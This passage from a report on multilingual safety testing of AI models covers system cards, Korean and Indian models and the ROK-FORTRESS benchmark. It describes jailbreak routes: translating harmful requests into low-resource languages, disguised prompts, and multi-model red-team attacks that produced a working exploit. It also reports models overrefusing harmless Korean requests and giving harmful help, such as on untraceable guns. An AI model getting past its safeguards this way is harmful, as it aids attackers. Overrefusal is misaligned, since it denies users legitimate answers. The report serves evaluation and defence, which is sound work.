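| IndicSafe | weapons, cyber offence, autonomy | topics from public debate in India | method stated, effect inferred |
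| Inspect India Evals | weapons, autonomy | focus on public services | starting point stated, effect inferred |
| IndoSafety and Qorǵau | weapons, cyber offence, autonomy | a borrowed list with local additions | borrowing stated, reason for the gap inferred |
| HausaSafeLM | weapons, autonomy, separate results for cybercrime | a borrowed list, then merged categories | changes stated, reason for merging inferred |
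| KT's attack test | separate public results for weapons | private prompts and grouped reporting | privacy stated, reason for grouping inferred |

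## Whether foreign developers' tests cover regional models

A developer in Seoul or Delhi might also decide to leave dangerous-capability tests to the large American laboratories. These companies have weapons and security specialists that a university team could never afford, and it would be wasteful for every country to repeat their work. But this division of labour only protects people in the region if three premises hold:

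- The large laboratories test thoroughly.
- Their results hold in other languages.
- Their results apply to the models that people in the region use.

The laboratories test extensively, but it is much less clear how much they test outside English. Their results also don't apply to a model that a regional developer has trained or altered.

### What the large laboratories find

Developers publish a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), which is over 200 pages long, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it.

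Anthropic tested Mythos for all three catastrophic risks and had outside groups attack the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In a cyber test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos wrote a complete exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts.

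OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also came out in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The companies' written policies are weaker than this testing might suggest. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The assessment covered commitments on paper, so a low score doesn't mean that a company tests carelessly. But a regional developer who relies on these companies also relies on them to respond well to a bad result.

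Foreign tests now show that the world's best models can help with a weapon, which undermines the simplest argument for relying on those tests. When the best models could give little help, the developer of a weaker model could reasonably assume that its own was harmless too. Now a weaker model could be anywhere between harmless and dangerous, and its developer would have to test it to find out.

### The languages of the tests

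Anthropic's test of direct harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. This is good coverage for a company's own refusal test, and four of the languages are very important to the regional developers discussed so far. The test does not include Japanese, Indonesian, Swahili or Hausa.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of these prompts. Anthropic publishes a single figure for all languages and policy areas, so weak spots could be hidden. Seven languages and 16 areas make 112 combinations. If each had the same number of prompts, it would account for 0.89% of the test, and all the failures (0.47%) could fall within one combination. The model could then have failed about 53% of the Hindi prompts in one policy area:

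0.47 / 0.89 ≈ 0.53

This extreme case is unlikely but possible given the published figure. Anthropic's usage rules forbid help with weapons and cyberattacks, so both are probably among the 16 areas. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as a single score, which would confirm or rule out this extreme case.

Anthropic also describes three outside attacks on Fable's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, which obtained useful information for two of 200 queries, neither in the clearly harmful half. Anthropic doesn't state the language of any of these attacks.

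There are no confirmed tests by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google of CBRN, cyber offence or autonomy risks in languages other than English. There is also no confirmed list of the languages used in OpenAI's or Google's refusal tests. Most of this work is probably in English, since the Frontier Model Forum describes evaluations of advanced cyber and CBRN capabilities as especially concentrated in English.

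The language of testing matters more for some kinds of test than for others. A dangerous capability found in English is a danger everywhere, because someone in Jakarta can write to a model in English or use a translator. Some capability tests, such as Anthropic's test of designing RNA sequences, barely depend on language. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so English tests can still miss some capabilities.

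Safeguards are more sensitive to language than dangerous capabilities are. A filter that detects a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Tamil. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the public depends heavily on Fable's filters. A regional developer can therefore rely on a foreign laboratory's finding that a model is dangerous, but has less reason to trust the laboratory's finding that the safeguards work.

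### Services built on a foreign model

Many regional products send users' questions to a foreign model through its programming interface, or API. A Korean company might build a legal assistant on Claude, for example. These products inherit the most protection of all the regional options, because the model retains its refusal training and the foreign developer's filters run on that developer's own computers.

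According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), such filters passed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer when Fable launched in June. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A company that builds on Fable should get similar protection, since Anthropic reserves the looser version for vetted customers.

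But a regional service doesn't get the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the claude.ai system prompt and through the API without one. The share of harmful responses was 0.47% with the prompt and 5.33% without it, about eleven times as high. Neither figure includes the filters, so harmful responses should be rarer in the finished product.

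Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail, so the gap is weak evidence about weapons. A regional company would also normally write its own system prompt, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than either of Anthropic's figures.

The company can check this fairly cheaply by sending the finished service prompts it should refuse, written in the company's own language. This tests the model, the filters and the system prompt together, so the company would still need to find the cause of any failure. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both, and recommends testing them separately.

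Testing one service also doesn't cover what an attacker can do with several models. Trajectory Labs obtained a working exploit in four sessions, and each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results on their own. Even so, an openly available regional model could supply those steps, and Anthropic's tests of Fable wouldn't show how readily that model would do so.

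### Models adapted from foreign open weights

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model and fine-tune it (train it further) on Korean or Indonesian text. The new model keeps most of the original's knowledge, including any dangerous knowledge. It also starts with the original's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but it has no external filters unless the regional developer adds them.

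Foreign open models vary widely in how much safety a regional model built on them can inherit. LG AI Research ran three of these foreign models on its in-house KGC-Safety test and on WildJailbreak, an English test that includes disguised harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | KGC-Safety | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 92.5% | 98.2% |
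| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 66.2% | 85.5% |

A developer who chose between DeepSeek and Qwen by their English scores would pick Qwen, which was the less safe of the two on LG's test. The two tests differ in content as well as language, so language may not be the reason they rank the models differently.

The choice still mattered in July 2026, when LG AI Research published averages over KGC-Safety and ROK-FORTRESS for newer open models. Qwen3.5 scored 89.0, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 71.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Max scored 65.2. Such models are also a problem for the division of labour, because Anthropic's tests of Claude don't help a developer who builds on DeepSeek.

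Fine-tuning can then weaken whatever safety the original model had, because it changes the same weights that make the model refuse. This can happen even when the new training data is harmless. Two regional models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did badly in tests described earlier, Sailor2 in Indonesian and SK Telecom's A.X-4.0-VL-Light on Korean prompts about weapons. Neither result proves that the further training caused the problem, because Qwen2.5 itself may have been weak in these languages. To find out, the developers would have to run the same prompts on the original and on their own version.

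Improving a model's skill in a language can also remove accidental protection. The HausaSafeLM results suggest that one model seemed safe mainly because its Hausa was poor.

Further training can also restore safety, as it did for Sailor2. A regional developer can therefore repair much of the damage with little effort, but must first check for it.

The original developer can test what others might turn its model into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber offence, and found that it stayed below the company's "High" risk level. This is the best example of a foreign test that covers regional models, though only those built on gpt-oss. The result holds for them at least until someone has better training methods or data than OpenAI had.

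### Models trained from scratch

Foreign developers' tests do not cover a model that a regional developer trains from scratch. LG developed one such model, K-EXAONE, with support from a Korean government programme for sovereign AI. It has 236 billion parameters, and LG trained it on 11 trillion tokens of text.

LG's technical report gives results in nine categories, including mathematics, coding and safety. The two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and KGC-Safety, measure how safely the model answers. None of the listed benchmarks is designed to measure dangerous knowledge or skill in CBRN or cyber offence.

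K-EXAONE is capable enough to make such a test worthwhile. It scored 79.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI thought gpt-oss needed a special study of biology and cyber offence before release, and no equivalent study of K-EXAONE is known. Similar science scores don't prove similar knowledge of weapons, since developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data.

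Korean law is unlikely to fill this gap. LG used about 1.5 × 10^24 operations to train K-EXAONE, about 1.5% of the threshold at which the AI Basic Act's strictest duties apply.

K-EXAONE is also safer in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. On KGC-Safety, it gave safe answers 96.1% of the time with reasoning and 88.4% without. Turning reasoning off, which a company might do to save money, therefore roughly tripled the failure rate.

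K-EXAONE 2.0, released in July 2026, has 750 billion parameters. LG replaced the first licence, which banned illegal uses, with Apache 2.0, which has no rules on acceptable use. Anyone can now download, alter and sell the model, and LG cannot recall it if a later test reveals a danger.

For this version, LG added a relevant test, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), an English–Korean benchmark that includes CBRNE tasks. K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 across ROK-FORTRESS and KGC-Safety. If this is a simple average of two percentages, the model scored at least 89.2 on ROK-FORTRESS, because its KGC-Safety score can't exceed 100. LG's announcement does not give a separate result for weapons. ROK-FORTRESS also tests only refusals, so it can't show what the model could do if someone removed them.

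India has similar models. Sarvam AI launched two in February 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of that month's AI summit in New Delhi, describes them as supporting 22 Indian languages. Sarvam is not known to have published a test of dangerous capabilities.

| Kind of regional model | What it inherits | What its developer still has to test |
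|---|---|---|
| Service built on a foreign model | training to refuse and the provider's filters | the finished service, in its users' languages |
| Model adapted from foreign open weights | knowledge, and refusals that further training may weaken | refusals after fine-tuning, and any new abilities |
| Model trained from scratch | nothing | refusals and dangerous capabilities |

### Regional frameworks and safety institutes

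Two of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed are regional developers: Naver in Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Naver's 2024 framework addresses misuse and loss of control. The company promised to assess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. G42's framework covers biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which develops the Falcon models, signed the same commitments in Seoul as Naver and G42 but is not among the twelve.

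A framework is evidence that a company takes a risk seriously enough to write it down, but regional frameworks have the same weaknesses as others. Stelling and colleagues scored G42 at 25% on whether it has an executive responsible for risk, because its framework mentions a similar role but doesn't describe it in detail. The median score was zero.

Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK did best of the ten open models on KSAFE-MM's Korean weapons prompts. The framework may have helped, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

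Government-backed institutes could test models whose developers have no framework. Japan, Korea, India and Singapore all have an AI safety institute, and their published work differs:

- **Korea's** has gone furthest on weapons with ROK-FORTRESS.
- **Singapore's** led the joint multilingual exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).
- **Japan's** took part in that exercise, as did Korea's.
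- **India's** has less to show on these risks, and the most relevant Indian tests come from the IT ministry.

ROK-FORTRESS and the joint exercise both test safeguards, so they don't replace the capability tests that a model trained from scratch needs. The institutes may do more in private. Foreign laboratories could also share their methods with the institutes, and each institute could apply them to the models developed in its own country, though regional developers might prefer a different division of the work.

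### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, the large laboratories promised to strengthen their testing across languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as one of two voluntary pledges in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on the 19th at the summit in New Delhi. The other is to publish anonymised data on how people use the companies' systems.

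Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists five American signatories (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta) and four Indian ones (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI). The Asia Group also lists Amazon and Cohere. The Indian signatories are regional developers, so the pledge also applies to models such as Sarvam's.

Published descriptions of the language pledge focus on how well AI works for more people. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the minister emphasised healthcare, agriculture, education and public services. This fits a broader shift in the summits' focus, from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to real-world impact by New Delhi, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

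Cohere's safety framework sets aside catastrophic risks, and the company could sign without changing that position. At the summit, its research arm launched open models for more than 70 languages. Cohere could keep its promise by testing these models only for accuracy and cultural knowledge.

At the same summit, Anthropic announced evaluations with the Indian partners Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Digital Green works on farming and Adalat AI on the courts, so these evaluations will probably test how useful models are in everyday work.

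The pledge is also hard to enforce. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it a clear but nonbinding commitment and a massive step forward, but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. The paper calls for independent researchers to test the models and for companies to publish detailed results from their own tests. For weapons, that could mean reporting a failure rate for each language.

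The companies are expected to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The Asia Group mentions a deadline for the usage data, the next summit in Geneva in 2027, but none for the language tests. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track companies' progress on this and earlier summit commitments. No signatory is yet known to have reported a CBRN or cyber test in a new language under the pledge.

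## A Korean test of weapons and terrorism requests in two languages

In May 2026, the American data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute published *ROK-FORTRESS* (ROK stands for Republic of Korea), a refusal test in English and Korean. It is the clearest exception to the lack of weapons tests outside English. The test is almost entirely about weapons, terrorism and serious crime, whereas KSAFE-MM and SalamahBench each have one weapons category among many.

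### The tasks

CBRNE accounts for 389 of the 1,235 tasks: 107 on chemical weapons, 85 on biological weapons, 77 on radiological or nuclear weapons and 120 on explosives. The other domains are political violence and terrorism (370), criminal and financial activity (382), and leaks of sensitive information about military sites and infrastructure (94).

The test has enough tasks for its results to be informative. If a model handled all 389 CBRNE tasks safely, the formula used for AnswerCarefully would give an upper limit of 0.8% on its failure rate. For the 85 biological tasks alone, the limit would be 3.5%.

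Each task has three parts:

- A harmful request, usually disguised, for example as fiction or research.
- A harmless request on a similar topic, which a good model should answer.
- A rubric of up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain.

Unlike in Do-Not-Answer, a model that refused everything would not come out best, because it would fail every harmless request.

Scale took 739 of the tasks from FORTRESS, its earlier English test, and its specialists wrote the other 496. The team also matched each type of harm with US, Korean and international law, including criminal law and arms-control treaties.

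### Separating language from setting

A translated prompt usually keeps its original places and institutions. If a model refuses a Korean request about an attack in Chicago, we still don't know how it would respond to one about Seoul. The *ROK-FORTRESS* team therefore varied the language and the national setting separately. The 670 tasks that depend on a particular country have four versions:

| | US setting | Korean setting |
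|---|---|---|
| **English** | original prompt | Korean places and institutions, in English |
| **Korean** | direct translation | Korean places and institutions, in Korean |

For example, the American military site Groom Lake becomes the Anheung test site in Korea. This rewriting is called transcreation. The other 565 tasks have no local content, so they have only an English and a Korean version. That makes 3,810 harmful prompts in total.

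People translated and adapted the tasks, and the team did not let them use AI tools to write prompts. A task without local content typically took 10 to 25 minutes, and one with local content took 30 to 60. At those rates, the whole set would take roughly 430 to 900 hours before review, or up to about half a year of one person's work. The team chose the translators for their Korean and their skill in cultural adaptation. This suggests that a refusal test for weapons doesn't need a weapons scientist who speaks the target language, at least if specialists have already written the prompts and rubrics in English.

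### The risk score

The rubric questions have different weights, because some information is more dangerous than other information. Korean policy experts set three tiers:

- **Weight 1** is for generic information that leaves most of the work to the attacker.
- **Weight 2** is for help with obtaining restricted materials or getting past security.
- **Weight 3** is for information that directly enables severe harm.

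The weights depend on the domain. Naming a dangerous substance has a weight of 1 under CBRNE, while explaining how to turn it into a weapon has a weight of 3. Under information leakage, just naming a sensitive military location has a weight of 3.

A safe refusal scores 0. For any other answer, the score is the total weight of the harmful items it contains, divided by the total weight of all items in the rubric. Suppose a rubric has five items with weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and an answer contains one item of weight 3 and one of weight 1:

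(3 + 1) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 4/10

That is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model's tier-weighted risk score is its average over all tasks, and lower is safer.

The score gives more detail than a count of refusals, but it isn't a failure rate. In the same example, an answer with the item of weight 2 and both items of weight 1 would also score 40, even though it contains nothing from the most dangerous tier. A model could average 10 by giving a fully harmful answer to one task in ten or a slightly harmful answer to every task. For CBRNE, the first pattern would probably be much more dangerous.

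Three AI judges (HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2) decide by majority vote whether an answer contains each item. On a sample of 97 tasks, their chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between two people. AI judges had the most trouble with CBRNE answers, and the panel's scores matched human scores less closely for translated Korean prompts than for the English originals. The three judges were also among the 14 models tested, so each had one of the three votes on its own answers.

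### Lower risk in Korean

The team tested five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five open models from the United States, China and France, and four Korean models. Their risk scores ranged from 6 to 51. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and three of the Korean models were among those that scored much higher.

Most models gave less harmful answers in Korean. The table shows how many points the average score fell when the team changed the language or the setting.

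| Domain | Tasks | From English to Korean | From US to Korean setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRNE | 389 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Political violence and terrorism | 370 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| Criminal and financial activity | 382 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| Information leakage | 94 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| All | 1,235 | 10.2 | 4.5 |

On the tasks without local content, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3. Mistral Large 3 fell the most, by 28 points. A Korean setting lowered the scores of all 14 models when the prompt was in English, and of 11 when it was in Korean.

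The two effects are not always additive. For K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching to Korean lowered the score by 7 to 8 points less in a Korean setting than in an American one. A developer who tested only translated American prompts would therefore overestimate how much safer switching to Korean makes these two models on prompts set in Korea.

Korean was safer on average, but there were many exceptions. The team examined 1,048 cases in which a model refused a request in one language and answered it in the other. In 711 of them, the model answered in English and refused in Korean, but in 336 it refused in English and answered in Korean. An attacker who can write in both languages needs only one of them to work, so those 336 cases are extra opportunities for misuse.

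Responses also varied with the setting of the request, in different directions in these examples. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with getting an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. The team chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

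### Plain requests

The harmful prompts in the main test are elaborate, and a disguise that works in English may not work after translation. To check this, the team reduced all 1,235 tasks to plain requests of one or two sentences, written by an AI model and reviewed by people. These results are the percentage of requests each model answered, not risk scores.

Models answered only 9.6% of the plain requests on average. The average difference between the languages almost vanished, with models answering 0.9 percentage points fewer requests in Korean. But this figure combines opposite effects:

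- The five closed models answered 4.5 points fewer requests in Korean than in English.
- The five open models from outside Korea answered 6.0 points more.

Six points is a large difference when models answer fewer than one request in ten overall. It is also more worrying for regional developers than the main result suggests, because many of them build on open models.

### Refusals of harmless requests

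Models also refused more harmless requests in Korean. The table gives the share of requests that models refused.

| Version | Harmful, closed models | Harmless, closed models | Harmful, open models | Harmless, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US setting or none | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, US setting or none | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
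| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

Between the first and last rows, closed models' refusals rose by 7.0 points for harmful requests and 7.7 points for harmless ones. The models became more cautious overall but no better at telling the two apart. This caution leads them to refuse more legitimate questions from Korean users about chemistry or security.

The team asked its writers to make the harmless requests close to harmful, so the refusal rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower.

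### The four Korean models

Three of the Korean models (HyperCLOVA X, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2) had above-average risk but seldom refused harmless requests. Upstage's Solar Open had low risk but refused about 19% of harmless requests, the most of any model. These results, from the paper's appendix, don't support its conclusion that Korean models consistently balance safety and usefulness well.

The table's middle two columns show how far the risk score fell, counting only disguised requests that the model didn't refuse. The last column shows how much less often the model answered plain requests in Korean than in English.

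| Model | Developer | From English to Korean | From US to Korean setting | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | Naver | 19.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| K-EXAONE | LG | 14.8 | 12.1 | near zero |
| Kanana 2 | Kakao | 8.0 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Solar Open | Upstage | 4.4 | 2.7 | near zero |

HyperCLOVA X answered at least 15% of the plain requests in English, since its rate was at least 15 percentage points higher in English than in Korean. A Korean developer that tests its model only in Korean could miss a weakness like this in English.

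The test may understate the risk from Korean models compared with American ones, because Scale's specialists refined the disguised prompts by trying them on American models. An attacker who spent the same effort on K-EXAONE or Solar Open would probably find prompts that work better against them.

### Two explanations for the difference

The team's first explanation is that translation may spoil whatever made the prompts effective, because the writers developed their wording and cultural details through repeated attempts in English on Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama. The writers had to rotate between models, which prevents a prompt from being tailored to a single model but not to English.

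For open models, the results on plain requests are good evidence for this explanation. If Korean itself made these models safer, they should also have been safer in Korean when the requests were not disguised. Instead, they were less safe in Korean than in English.

The second explanation is that models treat Korean as a sign of risk and become more cautious. This fits the closed models, which in Korean remained safer with plain requests and refused harmless requests more often. But refusals can't account for the whole effect, because 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean when the team excluded refusals.

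Another, simpler cause may be that some models write less detailed answers in Korean. This could explain part of Mistral's 28-point fall, but it is less convincing for HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE, which were built for Korean. Length is hard to compare because the Korean answers had fewer characters but more tokens than the English ones.

The team ruled out some measurement errors. When it ignored the weights and recorded only whether an answer contained any harmful item, the difference remained. Human ratings of the 97 sample tasks also showed lower risk in Korean for all five models in the sample, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

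Specialised prompts are the better explanation for open models, and general caution is the better explanation for closed ones. To help settle the question, specialists could run the reverse experiment by writing prompts in Korean, refining them on Korean models and translating them into English. If the English versions worked less well, the main result would reflect how the team wrote its prompts more than it reflects an effect of Korean.

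### Two tests with the opposite result

Two other Korean projects found that models are less safe when prompts are locally adapted. One is CAGE, a 2026 method that uses language models to generate culturally adapted prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* reports that attacks adapted to Korea succeeded more often in CAGE than direct translations. CAGE covers a broad range of harms and scores each attack as either a success or a failure.

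The other is the image test KSAFE-MM. Attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time in the original English test that Kim and colleagues adapted, and 38.2% of the time with Korean prompts adapted to local culture. To isolate the effect of local details, they separately gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, direct translations and adapted versions of the same prompts. Its failure rate was only 2.7 points higher on the adapted versions, at 40.1% compared with 37.4%.

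These results conflict less than they seem to, because a higher failure rate for a Qwen model in Korean is consistent with both tests. In ROK-FORTRESS, Qwen3 was one of the two models that were no safer in Korean, and open models in general were less safe with plain Korean requests.

The two tests still give different results for the Korean setting. Korean details made Qwen3-VL-8B slightly less safe in KSAFE-MM but made the much larger Qwen3-235B safer in ROK-FORTRESS. Images may be one reason, since they give an attacker another way to convey a request. The prompts also differ in origin. KT's model Mi:dm 2.0 wrote KSAFE-MM's disguised prompts for Korean topics, whereas those in ROK-FORTRESS were translated from English. The KSAFE-MM prompts sharply raised Gemma 27B's failure rate, which shows that disguises can work well in Korean and makes it more likely that translation weakened those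 in ROK-FORTRESS.

In KSAFE-MM, nine of the 12 models tested had a lower overall failure rate on the part about Korean culture than on the general part, but 11 had a higher failure rate for Weaponization on the Korean part. Kim and colleagues warn against treating differences between the two parts as an effect of culture, because the topics, images and wording all differ.

These failure rates depend heavily on the judging rule. On the cultural part, the average was 30.9% when one AI judge's vote was enough to count a response as a failure, but it would be 13.8% if both judges had to agree. The models' ranking on that part changed little between the two rules, so it is more reliable than the percentages.

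Both projects found that safer models can be overcautious. Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest failure rate (10.4%) on KSAFE-MM's cultural part, but refused 51.0% of the prompts. Refusing a harmful prompt is often right, but in a separate test, models with high refusal rates also tended to refuse safe prompts.

Kim and colleagues also used their method to build a Japanese pilot with 1,100 prompts. If the pilot keeps all 11 categories, it includes a weapons category, which AnswerCarefully lacks. However, they report only overall results, and they used Google's Gemini to check a sample of the prompts.

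### What the test leaves out

ROK-FORTRESS is at level 2 for weapons, level 1 for cyber offence and level 0 for autonomy risk. It places cybercrime in a group of 98 tasks on privacy and scams, along with phishing and leaks of personal data. Some information-leakage tasks concern weaknesses in power grids and telecommunications, and this information could help someone plan a cyberattack. But ROK-FORTRESS has no separate domain or score for finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems.

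The test also doesn't measure uplift, although its rubrics are meant to identify answers that would help an attacker. For information leakage, an answer counts as harmful if it appears to reveal something sensitive, whether or not the details are true. A model that invented the layout of a military base could therefore get the same score as one that revealed the real layout.

Korean is also only one language, and it has far more digital text than Hausa or Javanese. The team says others could apply its design to different countries, but the finding that models are safer in Korean may not hold for other languages.

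### LG's results for K-EXAONE 2.0

LG's announcement of K-EXAONE 2.0 gave only the average of its scores on ROK-FORTRESS and KGC-Safety, but the model's Hugging Face page, also by LG AI Research, lists the two scores separately.

| Model | ROK-FORTRESS | KGC-Safety |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 89.5 | 99.8 |
| K-EXAONE (earlier model) | 60.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.2 | 69.3 |
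| DeepSeek V4 Pro Max | 47.6 | 82.8 |

A higher score in this table means a safer model, the reverse of the risk score in the original paper. This is clear from the announcement, where LG AI Research presents its model's higher average as better than the other models' averages.

K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 28.6 points higher than its predecessor on ROK-FORTRESS, a large improvement. The page does not define the score or state which tasks and languages LG used, so readers can't convert the figures into the paper's risk scores. It also gives no separate result for CBRNE.

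The earlier K-EXAONE's results show why a general safety test is a poor substitute for one about weapons and terrorism. The model scored 96.1 on KGC-Safety, which suggests few remaining safety problems, but only 60.9 on ROK-FORTRESS. The ranking of foreign models also depends on the test, as DeepSeek did better than GLM on KGC-Safety but much worse on ROK-FORTRESS.

Better safety training may well explain K-EXAONE 2.0's improvement, but a model can also raise its score by refusing more requests. ROK-FORTRESS includes a harmless request for every task, but LG's table gives no results for these. Training on the test could also have raised the score, since 791 of the 1,235 tasks are public. Scale or the Korea AI Safety Institute could check for this by running K-EXAONE 2.0 on the 444 private tasks.

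## Experiments on whether refusals hold across languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages. Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives their success rate as 79%. Dahir's *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports that Deng and colleagues also found harmful answers more likely in such languages.

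In newer experiments, many models still refuse less reliably outside English, but their rates of harmful answers are rarely close to 79%, and some models are least safe in English. Most of these experiments test general harms such as theft, hate speech and breaches of privacy, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons and cyberattacks.

### The safety institutes' test of chatbots

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the exercise that Singapore led. Nine institutes and similar public bodies gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. An AI judge rated the answers, and people then checked its ratings.

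The five harm categories were privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). None covers CBRN. The institutes took 400 of the prompts from AILuminate, which has a weapons category, but they used four of its other categories. One of these, non-violent crime, includes hacking, so the exercise is at level 1 at most for cyber offence. The jailbreaking prompts come from a cybersecurity benchmark, but they test attacks on the model itself.

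Annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Two categories stood out:

- **Jailbreaking** was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.
- **Privacy** was worse in English than in other languages. English was about 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

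When the models refused, they generally gave a reason or suggested a legal alternative. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi they avoided a direct "no", which would sound impolite. A test that counted only blunt refusals would therefore underestimate safety in these languages. In five other languages, including Malay and Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

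Each result comes from a single run with few annotators, and both models are now old. The exercise is better evidence about how to run such a test, which was its stated purpose, than about current models.

### The institutes' test of AI agents

The same network then tested AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. It published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Only one of the exercise's two parts compared languages.

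One part of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but the smaller model did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or failing to finish it, so these rates reflect both safety and skill.

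The other part measured hacking skill. Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice system or solve a similar puzzle. They varied the randomness of the answers, the number of attempts, the length limit, the instructions and the tools, but not the language. Governments have therefore tested cyber capabilities and have tested safeguards across languages, but this exercise did not combine the two.

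*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the network's three published exercises and found no later one. It mentions that the earlier multilingual exercise also had a cybersecurity part, but Vij and colleagues' report on the ten languages has no results from that part.

### Harmful answers and unclear answers

Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests each in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other five languages were unsafe (9.3%). By the formula used for AnswerCarefully, the English result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.9%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

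Requests that came with background material made up a third of the test but led to 24 of the 35 unsafe answers. However, one AI model translated the requests and another labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked the translations or the labels. Gaikwad presents the experiment as evidence that a gap exists, not as a measurement of its size.

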